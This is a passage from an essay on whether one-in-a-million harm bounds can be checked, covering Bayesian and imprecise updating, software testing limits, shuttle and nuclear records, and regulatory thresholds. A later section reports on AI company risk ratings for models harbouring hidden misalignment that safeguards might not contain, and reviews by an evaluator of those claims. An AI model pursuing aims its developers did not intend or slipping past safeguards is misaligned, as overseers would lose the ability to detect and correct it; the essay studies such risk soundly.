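Suppose the engineers consider only hypotheses A and C and allow C any weight from 0 to 1. One distribution in the set gives C probability 1, and by Bayes' rule that probability remains 1 after any number of years without a blackout. The upper probability of harm therefore stays at $10^{-3}$. Gong and Meng prove more generally that if an event's probability can be anything from 0 to 1, any evidence with a positive lower probability leaves that range unchanged under both the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule.

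Excluding certainty in C makes a big difference. If C's weight is at most 0.99, with the rest on A, the upper probability falls to $10^{-6}$ after about 11,500 harm-free system-years. If the maximum weight is 0.999999, this takes about 20,700 harm-free system-years.

With a continuous range of harm rates, excluding certainty from the priors doesn't guarantee that the upper probability will fall. After a million harm-free years, the beta prior with $a = 10^9$ and $b = 1$ still gives a predictive probability of 99.9%. The set of all beta priors includes ones with arbitrarily large $a$, so its upper probability stays at 1. The engineers can prevent this by capping $a + b$, because the larger this sum is, the less the data change the predictive probability. If $a + b = 2$, the upper probability after $n$ harm-free years is $2/(n+2)$, which falls to the limit after about two million years.

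Dempster's rule can narrow a range that starts at complete ignorance. In Gong and Meng's version of the fight, which doesn't assume that the coin and the fight are independent, the rule gives the boxer a probability of exactly one half after the witness reports that the two results matched. They find this reasonable if the witness means that the coin decided the fight, but not if the witness just happened to see two results that agreed. Engineers who used the rule to overcome inertia would need to know which kind of evidence they had.

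*Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics* (Caprio and Gong, 2021) develops a different kind of update, in which the new probability of an observed category is a weighted average of its old probability and its observed frequency. A range from 0 to 1 then shrinks to a width equal to the weight on the old probability, but the user chooses that weight. With a weight of 0.001, the upper probability of a blackout could not fall below 0.001 however long the grid ran safely. To reach $10^{-6}$, the engineers would have to choose a weight below $10^{-6}$.

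Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, address both dilation and belief inertia by adding credal sets about credal sets, to represent confidence in one's confidence. They conjecture that as levels are added, the highest ones converge on a uniform distribution over the original set, and their simulations support this. But the result is then a single prior. For an event that either happens or doesn't, their uniform distribution is uniform over the harm rate. This is Laplace's prior, so the controller would again need about a million harm-free system-years to meet the limit.

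## Whether a one-in-a-million claim can be checked

Updating a harm bound can change it, but can't show that the original figure was false. If the engineers put the probability of a blackout at one in a million per year and the grid goes dark in its first week, they can reply that unlikely things sometimes happen. No outcome contradicts a probability strictly between 0 and 1. (A claim of exactly zero is different, since a single blackout would refute it.)

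### Ruling out the improbable

Refuting a probability requires a rule about which outcomes count against it. The usual rule is *Cournot's principle*, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustin Cournot. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), the principle is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli in 1713 and reports the mathematician Paul Lévy's view that it is the only connection between probability and reality.

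The event has to be chosen in advance because something improbable always happens. Any particular sequence of 20 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million, and one of those sequences will occur. We can be nearly certain that any given sequence won't occur, but these predictions can't all be correct. *Generalization of the Born rule* (2008) therefore restricts the principle to a single given event.

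Karl Popper, who thought scientific claims must be refutable, regarded ruling out very improbable events as a decision about method, and he saw no obvious place to draw the line. Donald Gillies proposed a more exact rule, which is roughly that a result refutes a hypothesis if it falls in a set of outcomes whose total probability is low, and each outcome in the set is much less probable than the most likely outcome overall. Under this rule, 20 heads in 20 tosses refutes the hypothesis that a coin is fair if you record only the number of heads. If you record the whole sequence, no result refutes it, because a fair coin produces every sequence with equal probability.

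*Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) separates a strong form of Cournot's principle, which applies to a single trial, from a weak form, which says only that an improbable event will happen very rarely in repeated trials. Checking the claim about the new grid controller requires the strong form. Suppose the regulator decides beforehand to reject any claim that gives a probability below one in a thousand to something that then happens. The regulator would then reject the engineers' figure of one in a million if there were a blackout in the controller's first year. But if the true rate is one in a thousand, as hypothesis C supposes, the year will pass without a blackout 999 times out of 1,000, so the rule would almost never catch the error, even though it can be applied to a single deployment.

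The regulator also has to name the controller before the year begins. If a million controllers each had exactly a one-in-a-million chance of causing a blackout in a given year, there would be a 63% chance of at least one blackout that year. Someone who waited for a blackout and then applied the rule to the controller that caused it would reject a true claim.

### What a year without harm is worth

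Bayesians don't need a threshold, because they compare hypotheses by how probable each made the record. A run of 3,000 harm-free system-years has a probability of 99.7% if the harm rate is $10^{-6}$ and 5% if it is $10^{-3}$. The record therefore favours the lower rate by about 20 to 1. Rates closer to the claim are much harder to exclude:

| Rival harm rate | Harm-free system-years that favour $10^{-6}$ by 20 to 1 | Time for a fleet of 10,000 |
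|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | Under 4 months |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 3 years |
| $10^{-5}$ | 330,000 | 33 years |
| $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 300 years |

A single blackout is far stronger evidence. With the engineers' original weights, it raises C from 0.01% to about 48%:

$$\frac{0.0001 \times 10^{-3}}{0.9 \times 10^{-8} + 0.0999 \times 10^{-6} + 0.0001 \times 10^{-3}} \approx 0.48.$$

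The predictive probability of another blackout in the next year rises from $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$. It would take about 6,900 harm-free system-years to restore the earlier odds between B and C.

Forecasters often measure their accuracy with a *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. In a year without harm, a forecast of $10^{-6}$ scores $-0.000001$ and a forecast of $10^{-3}$ scores $-0.001$, so the two are almost tied. In a year with harm, they score $-13.8$ and $-6.9$. The difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so scoring a record without harm provides no more evidence than the table above already shows.

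The *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), is worse for this purpose. Even in a year with a blackout, the two forecasts' scores differ by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A regulator who ranked developers by Brier score would hardly notice that one of them had been wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Why testing falls short

Two papers from the early 1990s argued that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft makers and others require of software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system meant to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. Testers would need to see at least one failure to estimate that probability directly. Butler and Finelli calculated that this would take an expected 1.1 million years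 with a single copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They then asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

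Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument. Suppose an observer starts out ignorant of the failure rate and sees a program run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time $t$ is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A program that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running for another ten. An observer needs a billion hours of failure-free operation to expect another billion with even odds. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before testing begins.

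That belief could come from the developers' record with earlier products. But by Laplace's rule of succession, a method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has one chance in twelve of failing next time. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, though not dramatically. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same problem, because its prior confidence also needs a source. Littlewood and Strigini's main objection to relying on machine-checked proof, that the formal description may be wrong, still applies despite major advances since 1993.

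They didn't conclude that such targets are meaningless. A limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour implies roughly a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That limit is a reasonable requirement, even if nobody can demonstrate in advance that a system meets it.

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. The grid controller might qualify because it acts only once a minute. At a tenth of a second per decision, a computer could simulate a year in 15 hours, and 10,000 computers could simulate a million years in two months. But this would test the controller against the world model without testing the world model itself. If the engineers who wrote the simulated grid left out the mechanism behind hypothesis C, the simulated controller would never start a cascade, however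 long it ran.

### Evidence from more common events

Frequent events help check a claim about a rare one only if both depend on the assumption in doubt. Lines on a grid fail far more often than the whole grid does, so the engineers can check how well each hypothesis predicts line faults. Suppose a region averages one fault a day. If faults occur independently, as hypothesis A supposes, the chance that a year will include a day with ten or more is only about one in 25,000. One such day would count heavily against A. But if C predicts the same line faults as A and differs only in what the controller's commands can set off, fault records would not help check that difference.

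Statisticians make comparisons like this with *posterior predictive tests*. They fit a model to the data, use it to generate many artificial records, and see whether the real record would be unusual among them. The test is often lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. The choice of which feature to compare matters even more. After one controller has run for ten years without a blackout, a test that counts blackouts is useless, because under each of the three hypotheses at least 99% of the artificial records would contain none. The largest number of faults in a day is a better choice, provided the engineers choose it before looking at the real record.

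A model that predicts ordinary accidents well may still miss the most damaging ones. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) analyzes 174 nuclear incidents and accidents since 1946 and finds that the Fukushima disaster caused nearly 60% of the total damage. An analyst with data on only the other 173 events would have seen about 40% of the damage.

Near misses are closer to the event. Suppose that under C the controller's commands start small cascades, and one in a hundred of these grows into a blackout. A harm rate of one in a thousand then implies one small cascade every ten system-years. Under C, the probability of seeing none in thirty system-years would be only 5%, so the engineers could get the same evidence a hundred times faster than by waiting for blackouts. But the gain depends entirely on the one-in-a-hundred figure. If nearly every cascade under C grows into a blackout, there will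 be few near misses to see.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows how such evidence can change a calculated risk. In an example with machine-learned perception on a runway, data on how well the safety barriers perform raise the computed probability of an accident from $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$. In another example, the risk exceeds its target, which can happen without any harm occurring. These calculations depend on a risk model to determine how a weaker barrier affects the probability of an accident. If the model omits a way for an accident to bypass the barriers, good barrier data will be falsely reassuring.

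People can also mistake a near miss for evidence of safety. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, argued that the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was evidence that something was wrong.

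Data on components are easier to collect because components fail often enough to count. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of $1/n$, both fail at a rate of $1/n^2$. Two relays that each fail once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million. If one in ten failures has a cause that disables both relays, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The one-in-a-million figure therefore depends on independence, which is a poor assumption for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

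Measuring the joint failure rate directly would bring back the original testing problem. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) make a related criticism of nuclear risk calculations, arguing that they cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the events that challenge them, and that the resulting figures tend to be too low. For example, a single storm could cut a plant's power supply and flood its backup generators.

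Another way to check the claim is to examine the forecaster's record. Forecasters are *calibrated* if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% probability happen. Verifying calibration at one in a million would take millions of forecasts. Detecting gross overconfidence takes far fewer. If events given a one-in-a-million probability happened one time in a thousand, a few thousand forecasts would probably reveal it. Good calibration at 10% or 50% is little evidence of good calibration at one in a million, since a weather service can predict rain very well without knowing anything about once-in-a-millennium floods.

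Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applies the idea to safety claims as a class, which he describes as "so often wrong". In his illustration, 90% of newly certified airliner models meet a limit of $10^{-7}$ accidents per flight and the other 10% have a rate of $10^{-2}$. A passenger who knows nothing more about a new model faces a risk of about $10^{-3}$ per flight. Strigini recommends a backup claim, a weaker limit that would hold even if the main one failed. If the bad models had a rate of at most $10^{-4}$, the passenger's risk would fall to about $10^{-5}$. The link between the old claims and the new one is their similarity, so the reference class problem returns.

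### Where the accidents are numerous enough to count

The space shuttle's record is an unusually clear test of NASA's two estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle, which were 1 in 100,000 per flight from management and 1 in 100 from working engineers. Two of the 135 flights ended in a loss. The probability of at least two losses is 39% if the risk was 1 in 100, and about one in 1.1 million if it was 1 in 100,000. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times as probable under the engineers' estimate as under management's.

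Before the first loss, the flight record slightly favoured management's estimate over the engineers', by 1.3 to 1, because twenty-four successful flights had a probability of almost 100% on management's figure and 79% on the engineers'. Anyone who judged the two estimates by results alone would have preferred the worse one until the accident.

NASA's later estimates appear to fit the shuttle's record much better than its earlier ones. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, reports a mean risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59, and finds this consistent with two losses in the first 129 missions. But the analysts built that model after both accidents and used what they had learned from them, so the agreement is not an independent test.

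Analysts have also used the later model to estimate the risk of the early flights. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report a hindsight estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight, whereas earlier predictions had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. They estimate that just before the *Challenger* accident, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents. If the risk was around 1 in 12 throughout, the shuttle had about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights, so either the programme was lucky or the hindsight estimate is somewhat too high.

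Nuclear reactors provide more years of operation, but the number of accidents is less certain. The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives three to five, depending on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima count as one event or three. Broader counts of core damage reach eight. For each of these counts, the table shows the probability of at least that many events in 15,000 reactor-years, assuming they are independent.

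| Events counted | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 20,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1% | 1 in 1.8 million |
| 8 | 0.02% | 1 in 780,000 | 1 in 180 billion |

The middle row overstates the evidence against the claimed rates because it treats the three cores at Fukushima as independent. A worldwide average of 1 in 100,000 is still hard to defend whatever one counts, but whether 1 in 20,000 is defensible depends on that choice. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, concludes that the record rules out the industry's calculations with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied over time and between regions. An operator could still argue that a new plant is much safer than the old average, and past accidents can't show whether that is true.

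Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that analysts don't yet know or appreciate. Early in a programme, total risk was about 10 times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, 3 times for the American Atlas, and about equal to the known risk for Delta, which used improved versions of proven parts. For reactors, they suggest a factor of 4 to 10. If the grid engineers multiplied their predictive probability of $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ by 5, the controller would be just over the limit.

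These factors come from systems with known risks far above one in a million. The factors are probably too small for much lower figures, because an overlooked risk, like a flawed argument, changes a lower figure by a larger proportion.

### Colliders and courts

Some claims concern events that could happen only once. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva began running in 2008, critics said it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Courts can halt activities that endanger life. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) asks how a judge could assess such a claim.

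The physicists' reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 they said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that this collider might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN, which runs the collider, then argued that any black hole would quickly evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. A new analysis in 2008 relied partly on white dwarfs, dense stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for a very long time. If such collisions could make dangerous black holes, certain white dwarfs should no longer exist.

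This check is indirect and relies on the many times the same experiment has already occurred in nature. In a talk, one of the physicists behind the analysis mentioned a probability below $10^{-40}$. According to Johnson, this was the probability that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the danger were real. A judge could easily mistake this probability of the evidence given the danger for the probability of the danger itself.

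If the argument is sound, the star's survival favours safety by $10^{40}$ to 1. Johnson, like Ord and colleagues, points out that the probability of a flaw in the argument is far higher than 1 in $10^{40}$. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a flaw that would let the star survive even if the collider were dangerous. The star's survival then has a probability of about 1% if the danger is real, so it favours safety by only about 100 to 1. Observing more white dwarfs would not help if the same flaw affected the argument about all of them.

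American courts have sometimes relied on computed risks, as when a federal court refused in 1997 to stop the launch of *Cassini*, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. Johnson thinks courts should assess frontier experiments qualitatively instead. A judge would ask how many judgement calls the safety argument required, who wrote the assessment, and what stake they had in the result. All five members of CERN's safety group, for example, came from its own theory division. The judge could also compare what the experts say about the experiment with what they say in other contexts.

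This approach can help a judge decide how much to trust a figure, but it doesn't provide a replacement figure. Nearly every expert on a frontier experiment has ties to the people running it, so the approach could count against safe experiments as well as dangerous ones. Johnson himself says the history of the arguments doesn't show that the collider is dangerous.

### Survivors see only survival

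The Earth has also survived billions of years of cosmic rays, but using its survival as evidence of safety ignores an *observation selection effect*, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this problem in the American collider analysis.

How much this effect matters depends on what is unknown. If some planets are dangerous and others are safe, most survivors live on safe ones, so survival is evidence of safety. If the danger comes from a law of physics, it is the same everywhere. A large enough universe will have some survivors even if the law is deadly, and they will see the same clean record as people in a safe universe. A deadly universe would have fewer survivors, and philosophers disagree about whether this should affect what a survivor believes.

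The white dwarf argument avoids the problem because astronomers would still be here to notice if distant stars had disappeared. Tegmark and Bostrom's repaired argument about colliders uses how late the Earth formed compared with other planets, which survival alone doesn't guarantee. If disasters were common, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early.

A milder form of selection affects the grid. Blackouts leave witnesses, but utilities tend to withdraw a design after a serious one. Suppose 100 designs each run for 1,000 system-years, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout in each. About 37 designs will have no blackouts and stay in service. A regulator who looks only at designs still in use will see 37 perfect records. She can correct for this by counting the 63 withdrawn designs, but that correction is impossible when an accident leaves no one to do the counting.

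### Is a range harder to refute than a point?

A range of harm rates is false only if every rate in it is false. Observed harm therefore refutes a range only if it refutes the highest rate, and a record without harm refutes it only if harm was likely even at the lowest rate. The table is based on a threshold of 1% and the assumption that system-years are independent.

| Claim about the harm rate | Blackouts in 10,000 system-years needed to refute it | Harm-free system-years needed to refute it |
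|---|---|---|
| Exactly $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 4.6 million |
| At most $10^{-6}$ | 1 | Impossible |
| Between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$ | 2 | 46 million |
| At most $10^{-3}$ | 19 | Impossible |
| Between 0 and 1 | Impossible | Impossible |

Blackouts can refute an upper limit of $10^{-6}$ as easily as an exact figure of $10^{-6}$. A record with too few blackouts can refute only the exact figure, but this difference would not concern a regulator. A higher upper limit is harder to refute, so a developer who wanted never to be proved wrong would quote a very high one. The regulator's own limit of $10^{-6}$ gives developers a reason to quote low limits instead. Such claims are easy to refute in principle, but operating experience will rarely test them.

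The engineers' credal range, from $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$, is harder to refute than a range of harm rates with the same endpoints, because its values are averages over hypotheses. If the harm rate were known to be $10^{-5}$, the probability of five or more blackouts in 10,000 system-years would be below one in ten million. But if the same hypothesis holds for the whole fleet, the distribution that gives C a weight of 0.01 puts that probability at nearly 1%, since C predicts about ten blackouts. Five blackouts would be strong evidence against hypotheses A and B, but the engineers could fairly say that their credal set had allowed for C.

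## Stating tiny and uncertain risks to regulators and the public

Regulators can seldom tell from operating experience whether a limit of one in a million holds, so they mostly have to act on the figure that engineers give them. Aviation, nuclear and space regulators have done this for decades. Their limits are in different units, and the regulators differ on which figure must stay below the limit.

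### Limits per hour, per year and per launch

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits from several industries, and *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects many more. The table lists five of the best-known limits.

| What the limit covers | Limit | Unit | Figure that has to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | $10^{-9}$ | Flight-hour | Average over the flights of that type of aircraft |
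| US nuclear plants: damage to the reactor core | $10^{-4}$ | Reactor-year | Mean of the analysts' distribution |
| UK nuclear sites: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above $10^{-4}$, broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$ | Year | Best estimate |
| US rocket launches: casualties among the public | $10^{-4}$ | Launch | Expected number |
| US rocket launches: the most endangered member of the public | $10^{-6}$ | Launch | Probability for that person |

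Most of the 100,000-fold difference between the aviation limit and the looser American nuclear one comes from their units. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Systems such as controls and hydraulics caused about a tenth of these, or $10^{-7}$ per flight-hour. The FAA assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the $10^{-7}$ among them, so the limit of $10^{-9}$ applies to each kind of failure. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year and only just meets all 100 limits has a yearly probability of disaster of about $3 \times 10^{-4}$, three times the nuclear limit for core damage.

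Whether a limit applies to each hazard or to their total can change what a developer has to prove. American launch rules used to allow $30 \times 10^{-6}$ for each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). The FAA replaced these with a single limit of $10^{-4}$, which is about the same in total but lets a company offset more risk from one hazard with less from another. A grid regulator who set a limit of $10^{-6}$ for each of ten kinds of accident would allow a total of up to $10^{-5}$.

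All five limits apply to a mean or a best estimate, although the last one concerns the person in the worst position. A grid regulator who copied this practice would look first at the predictive probability, and the controller would pass. But aviation regulators don't rely on the mean alone. Under American rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure. With a similar rule, a grid regulator would reject any controller that can start a cascade with one command, so the engineers would have to rule out hypothesis C instead of arguing about its weight.

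Under the British scheme, an operator whose risk falls in the middle band, between the two limits, must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable". If the grid regulator used the same two numbers for blackouts, the engineers' predictive probability would be broadly acceptable, their upper probability would fall in the middle band, and the probability under their worst single hypothesis would be unacceptable.

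Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries, which may be why a limit of $10^{-6}$ per year for an individual's death is so common. Regulators agree much less about large accidents. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat $10^{-4}$ per year as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations set that threshold at $10^{-9}$. The American core damage figure comes from health goals based on accident and cancer rates in the 1980s, and according to Zamalloa-Chion, nobody has recalculated it since.

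So a limit of one in a million is partly a convention. A convention can still be useful, because it can stop companies from choosing their own standard. A regulator who adopts the number without its unit, or without the rule about single failures, adopts only part of the standard.

### Thresholds for AI

To apply such a limit to an AI system, somebody must estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this kind of *risk threshold* from two substitutes that are easier to measure. A *compute threshold* depends on how much computation went into training a model. A *capability threshold* depends on what the model can do, such as whether it can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

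Risk thresholds have the advantage of applying to harm itself, which depends not only on how dangerous a capability is but also on who can get access to it and how prepared society is. Measuring different dangers in the same unit would also help a company decide whether to spend its next million dollars on preventing cyberattacks or biological attacks. And a company that sets its limit before seeing the estimate can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

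However, the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate people to assess each step towards a catastrophe. For a biological attack, one assessor might consider how much a model helps with the idea and another how much it helps with acquiring the materials. Dividing the work makes it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate, but it could also make that estimate too low, because people who work separately may miss a cause that makes several steps easier at once.

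Koessler and colleagues mainly object that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. They therefore recommend an indirect method. A company would set a threshold for acceptable risk, work out which capabilities would push the risk above it without further safeguards, and then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities, while still taking the threshold into account.

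The indirect method still requires an uncertain estimate of how likely a given capability is to lead to harm. Someone makes this estimate once, when setting the capability threshold, and it is then easy to forget. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies were mostly asking whether a capability *could* cause great harm, without asking how likely that was.

A probability of harm from AI also needs a stated time period and baseline. Koessler and colleagues think a 12-month period might suit a company's planning, but developing a biological weapon can take several years, so a yearly figure could leave out the harm it was meant to cover. If AI adds to an existing danger, the threshold should usually apply to the increase, which depends on the baseline. If each company includes its competitors' models in the baseline, every company can say that its own model adds very little.

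Official requirements leave companies mostly free to choose how they state tiny and uncertain risks. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define using capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define tiers of risk and estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it sets no maximum probability. Companies may give the estimate as a probability distribution, a score, a matrix or a qualitative description.

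The laboratories' own frameworks have also relied on capabilities. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability at which such harm becomes unacceptable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses "critical capability levels" and also gives no probability of catastrophe.

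Even a clear threshold has little effect if crossing it has no consequences. A critic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He may be right, but the change weakens one of the better arguments for thresholds, that they oblige a company to act on its estimates.

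### A risk rated "low"

Anthropic publishes reports that rate catastrophic risks in words. An earlier report rated the overall risk that a model might sabotage the organisation using it as "very low but not negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means harm from a model that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has increased, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold.

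Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches the new rating through a chain of smaller judgements. For example, it considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they do, it considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 80%, and another might take them to mean 10% and 55%. For the first reader, the chance of a hidden misalignment that the safeguards would not contain is $0.01 \times 0.2 = 0.2\%$. For the second it is $0.1 \times 0.45 = 4.5\%$, more than 20 times higher. Both are reading the words in an ordinary way. (Neither figure is a probability of catastrophe, since the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be able to carry it out.)

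METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

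Anthropic and its reviewers therefore agreed on the rating but disagreed about much of the argument for it. The reason the risk is low affects how long the rating lasts. If the model is well aligned, a similar but more capable successor might be safe too. If the model just isn't very capable, the rating no longer applies once a more capable one arrives. Readers could have learned this from a statement of the conditions under which the rating stops holding, but not from the rating or a probability alone.

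METR's other reviews show similar gaps between a risk rating and its support. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

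Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside verification is premature until companies make structured, standardised claims that someone could verify or falsify. She also thinks it is hard to bound the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, so a company that standardises its claims may still have no reliable figures to put in them.

### Words for probabilities

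The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tries to make its verbal ratings more precise by giving each term a numerical range. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%.

In a 2014 study, David Budescu and colleagues tested whether the public understands these terms. They showed sentences from IPCC reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Some participants saw only the verbal term and could consult the panel's table of meanings. Others saw the numerical range beside the term in the sentence. People generally gave answers closer to 50% than the scientists intended, so they took "very unlikely" events to be more probable than the term officially means. Putting the range in the sentence brought their answers closer to the official meaning. An earlier experiment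 by Budescu's group found that people's interpretations also varied with their views on climate change.

Numerical ranges would help readers of an AI company's report, but the IPCC's scale is far too coarse for harm bounds. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%. All four of the engineers' figures for the grid controller would get that label, although the highest is almost 5,000 times the lowest and two exceed the regulator's limit.

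### Small numbers and their denominators

Many people have trouble understanding even simple numerical risks. Isaac Lipkus and colleagues reported in 2001 that 16% to 20% of highly educated volunteers wrongly answered the easiest questions in their test, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk.

People also pay too much attention to the numerator of a fraction, which psychologists call *denominator neglect*. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rating causes of death judged cancer riskier when they read that it kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice the first. An engineer could take advantage of this by writing "0.2 blackouts per million years", while an opponent could use the upper probability to write "10 blackouts per million years", and neither would have to mention hypothesis C.

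The common "1 in X" format has a different problem, which is that a larger number means a smaller risk. Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people also perceive a chance of 1 in 200 as larger than the same chance written as 5 in 1,000. A later analysis by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the first experiments had suggested. The safest practice is to use one denominator throughout a document. For the grid, the four figures would be 0.21, 1, 10 and 1,000 per million system-years, which at least makes their order obvious.

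Another approach is to compare a tiny risk with familiar ones. Howard invented the *micromort*, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Accidents and violence expose the average person in Britain to roughly one micromort a day. A limit of $10^{-6}$ per person per year therefore allows an industry to add about as much risk of death in a year as accidents and violence pose in a day.

Comparing a small risk with familiar ones makes its size clear, but it can mislead. Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, so comparing the risk from a power grid with that of skydiving may only annoy the people the grid serves. Peter Sandman and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by a risk shown near the top of a "risk ladder" chart than by the same risk shown lower down, so whoever chooses the comparisons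 has some control over the reaction.

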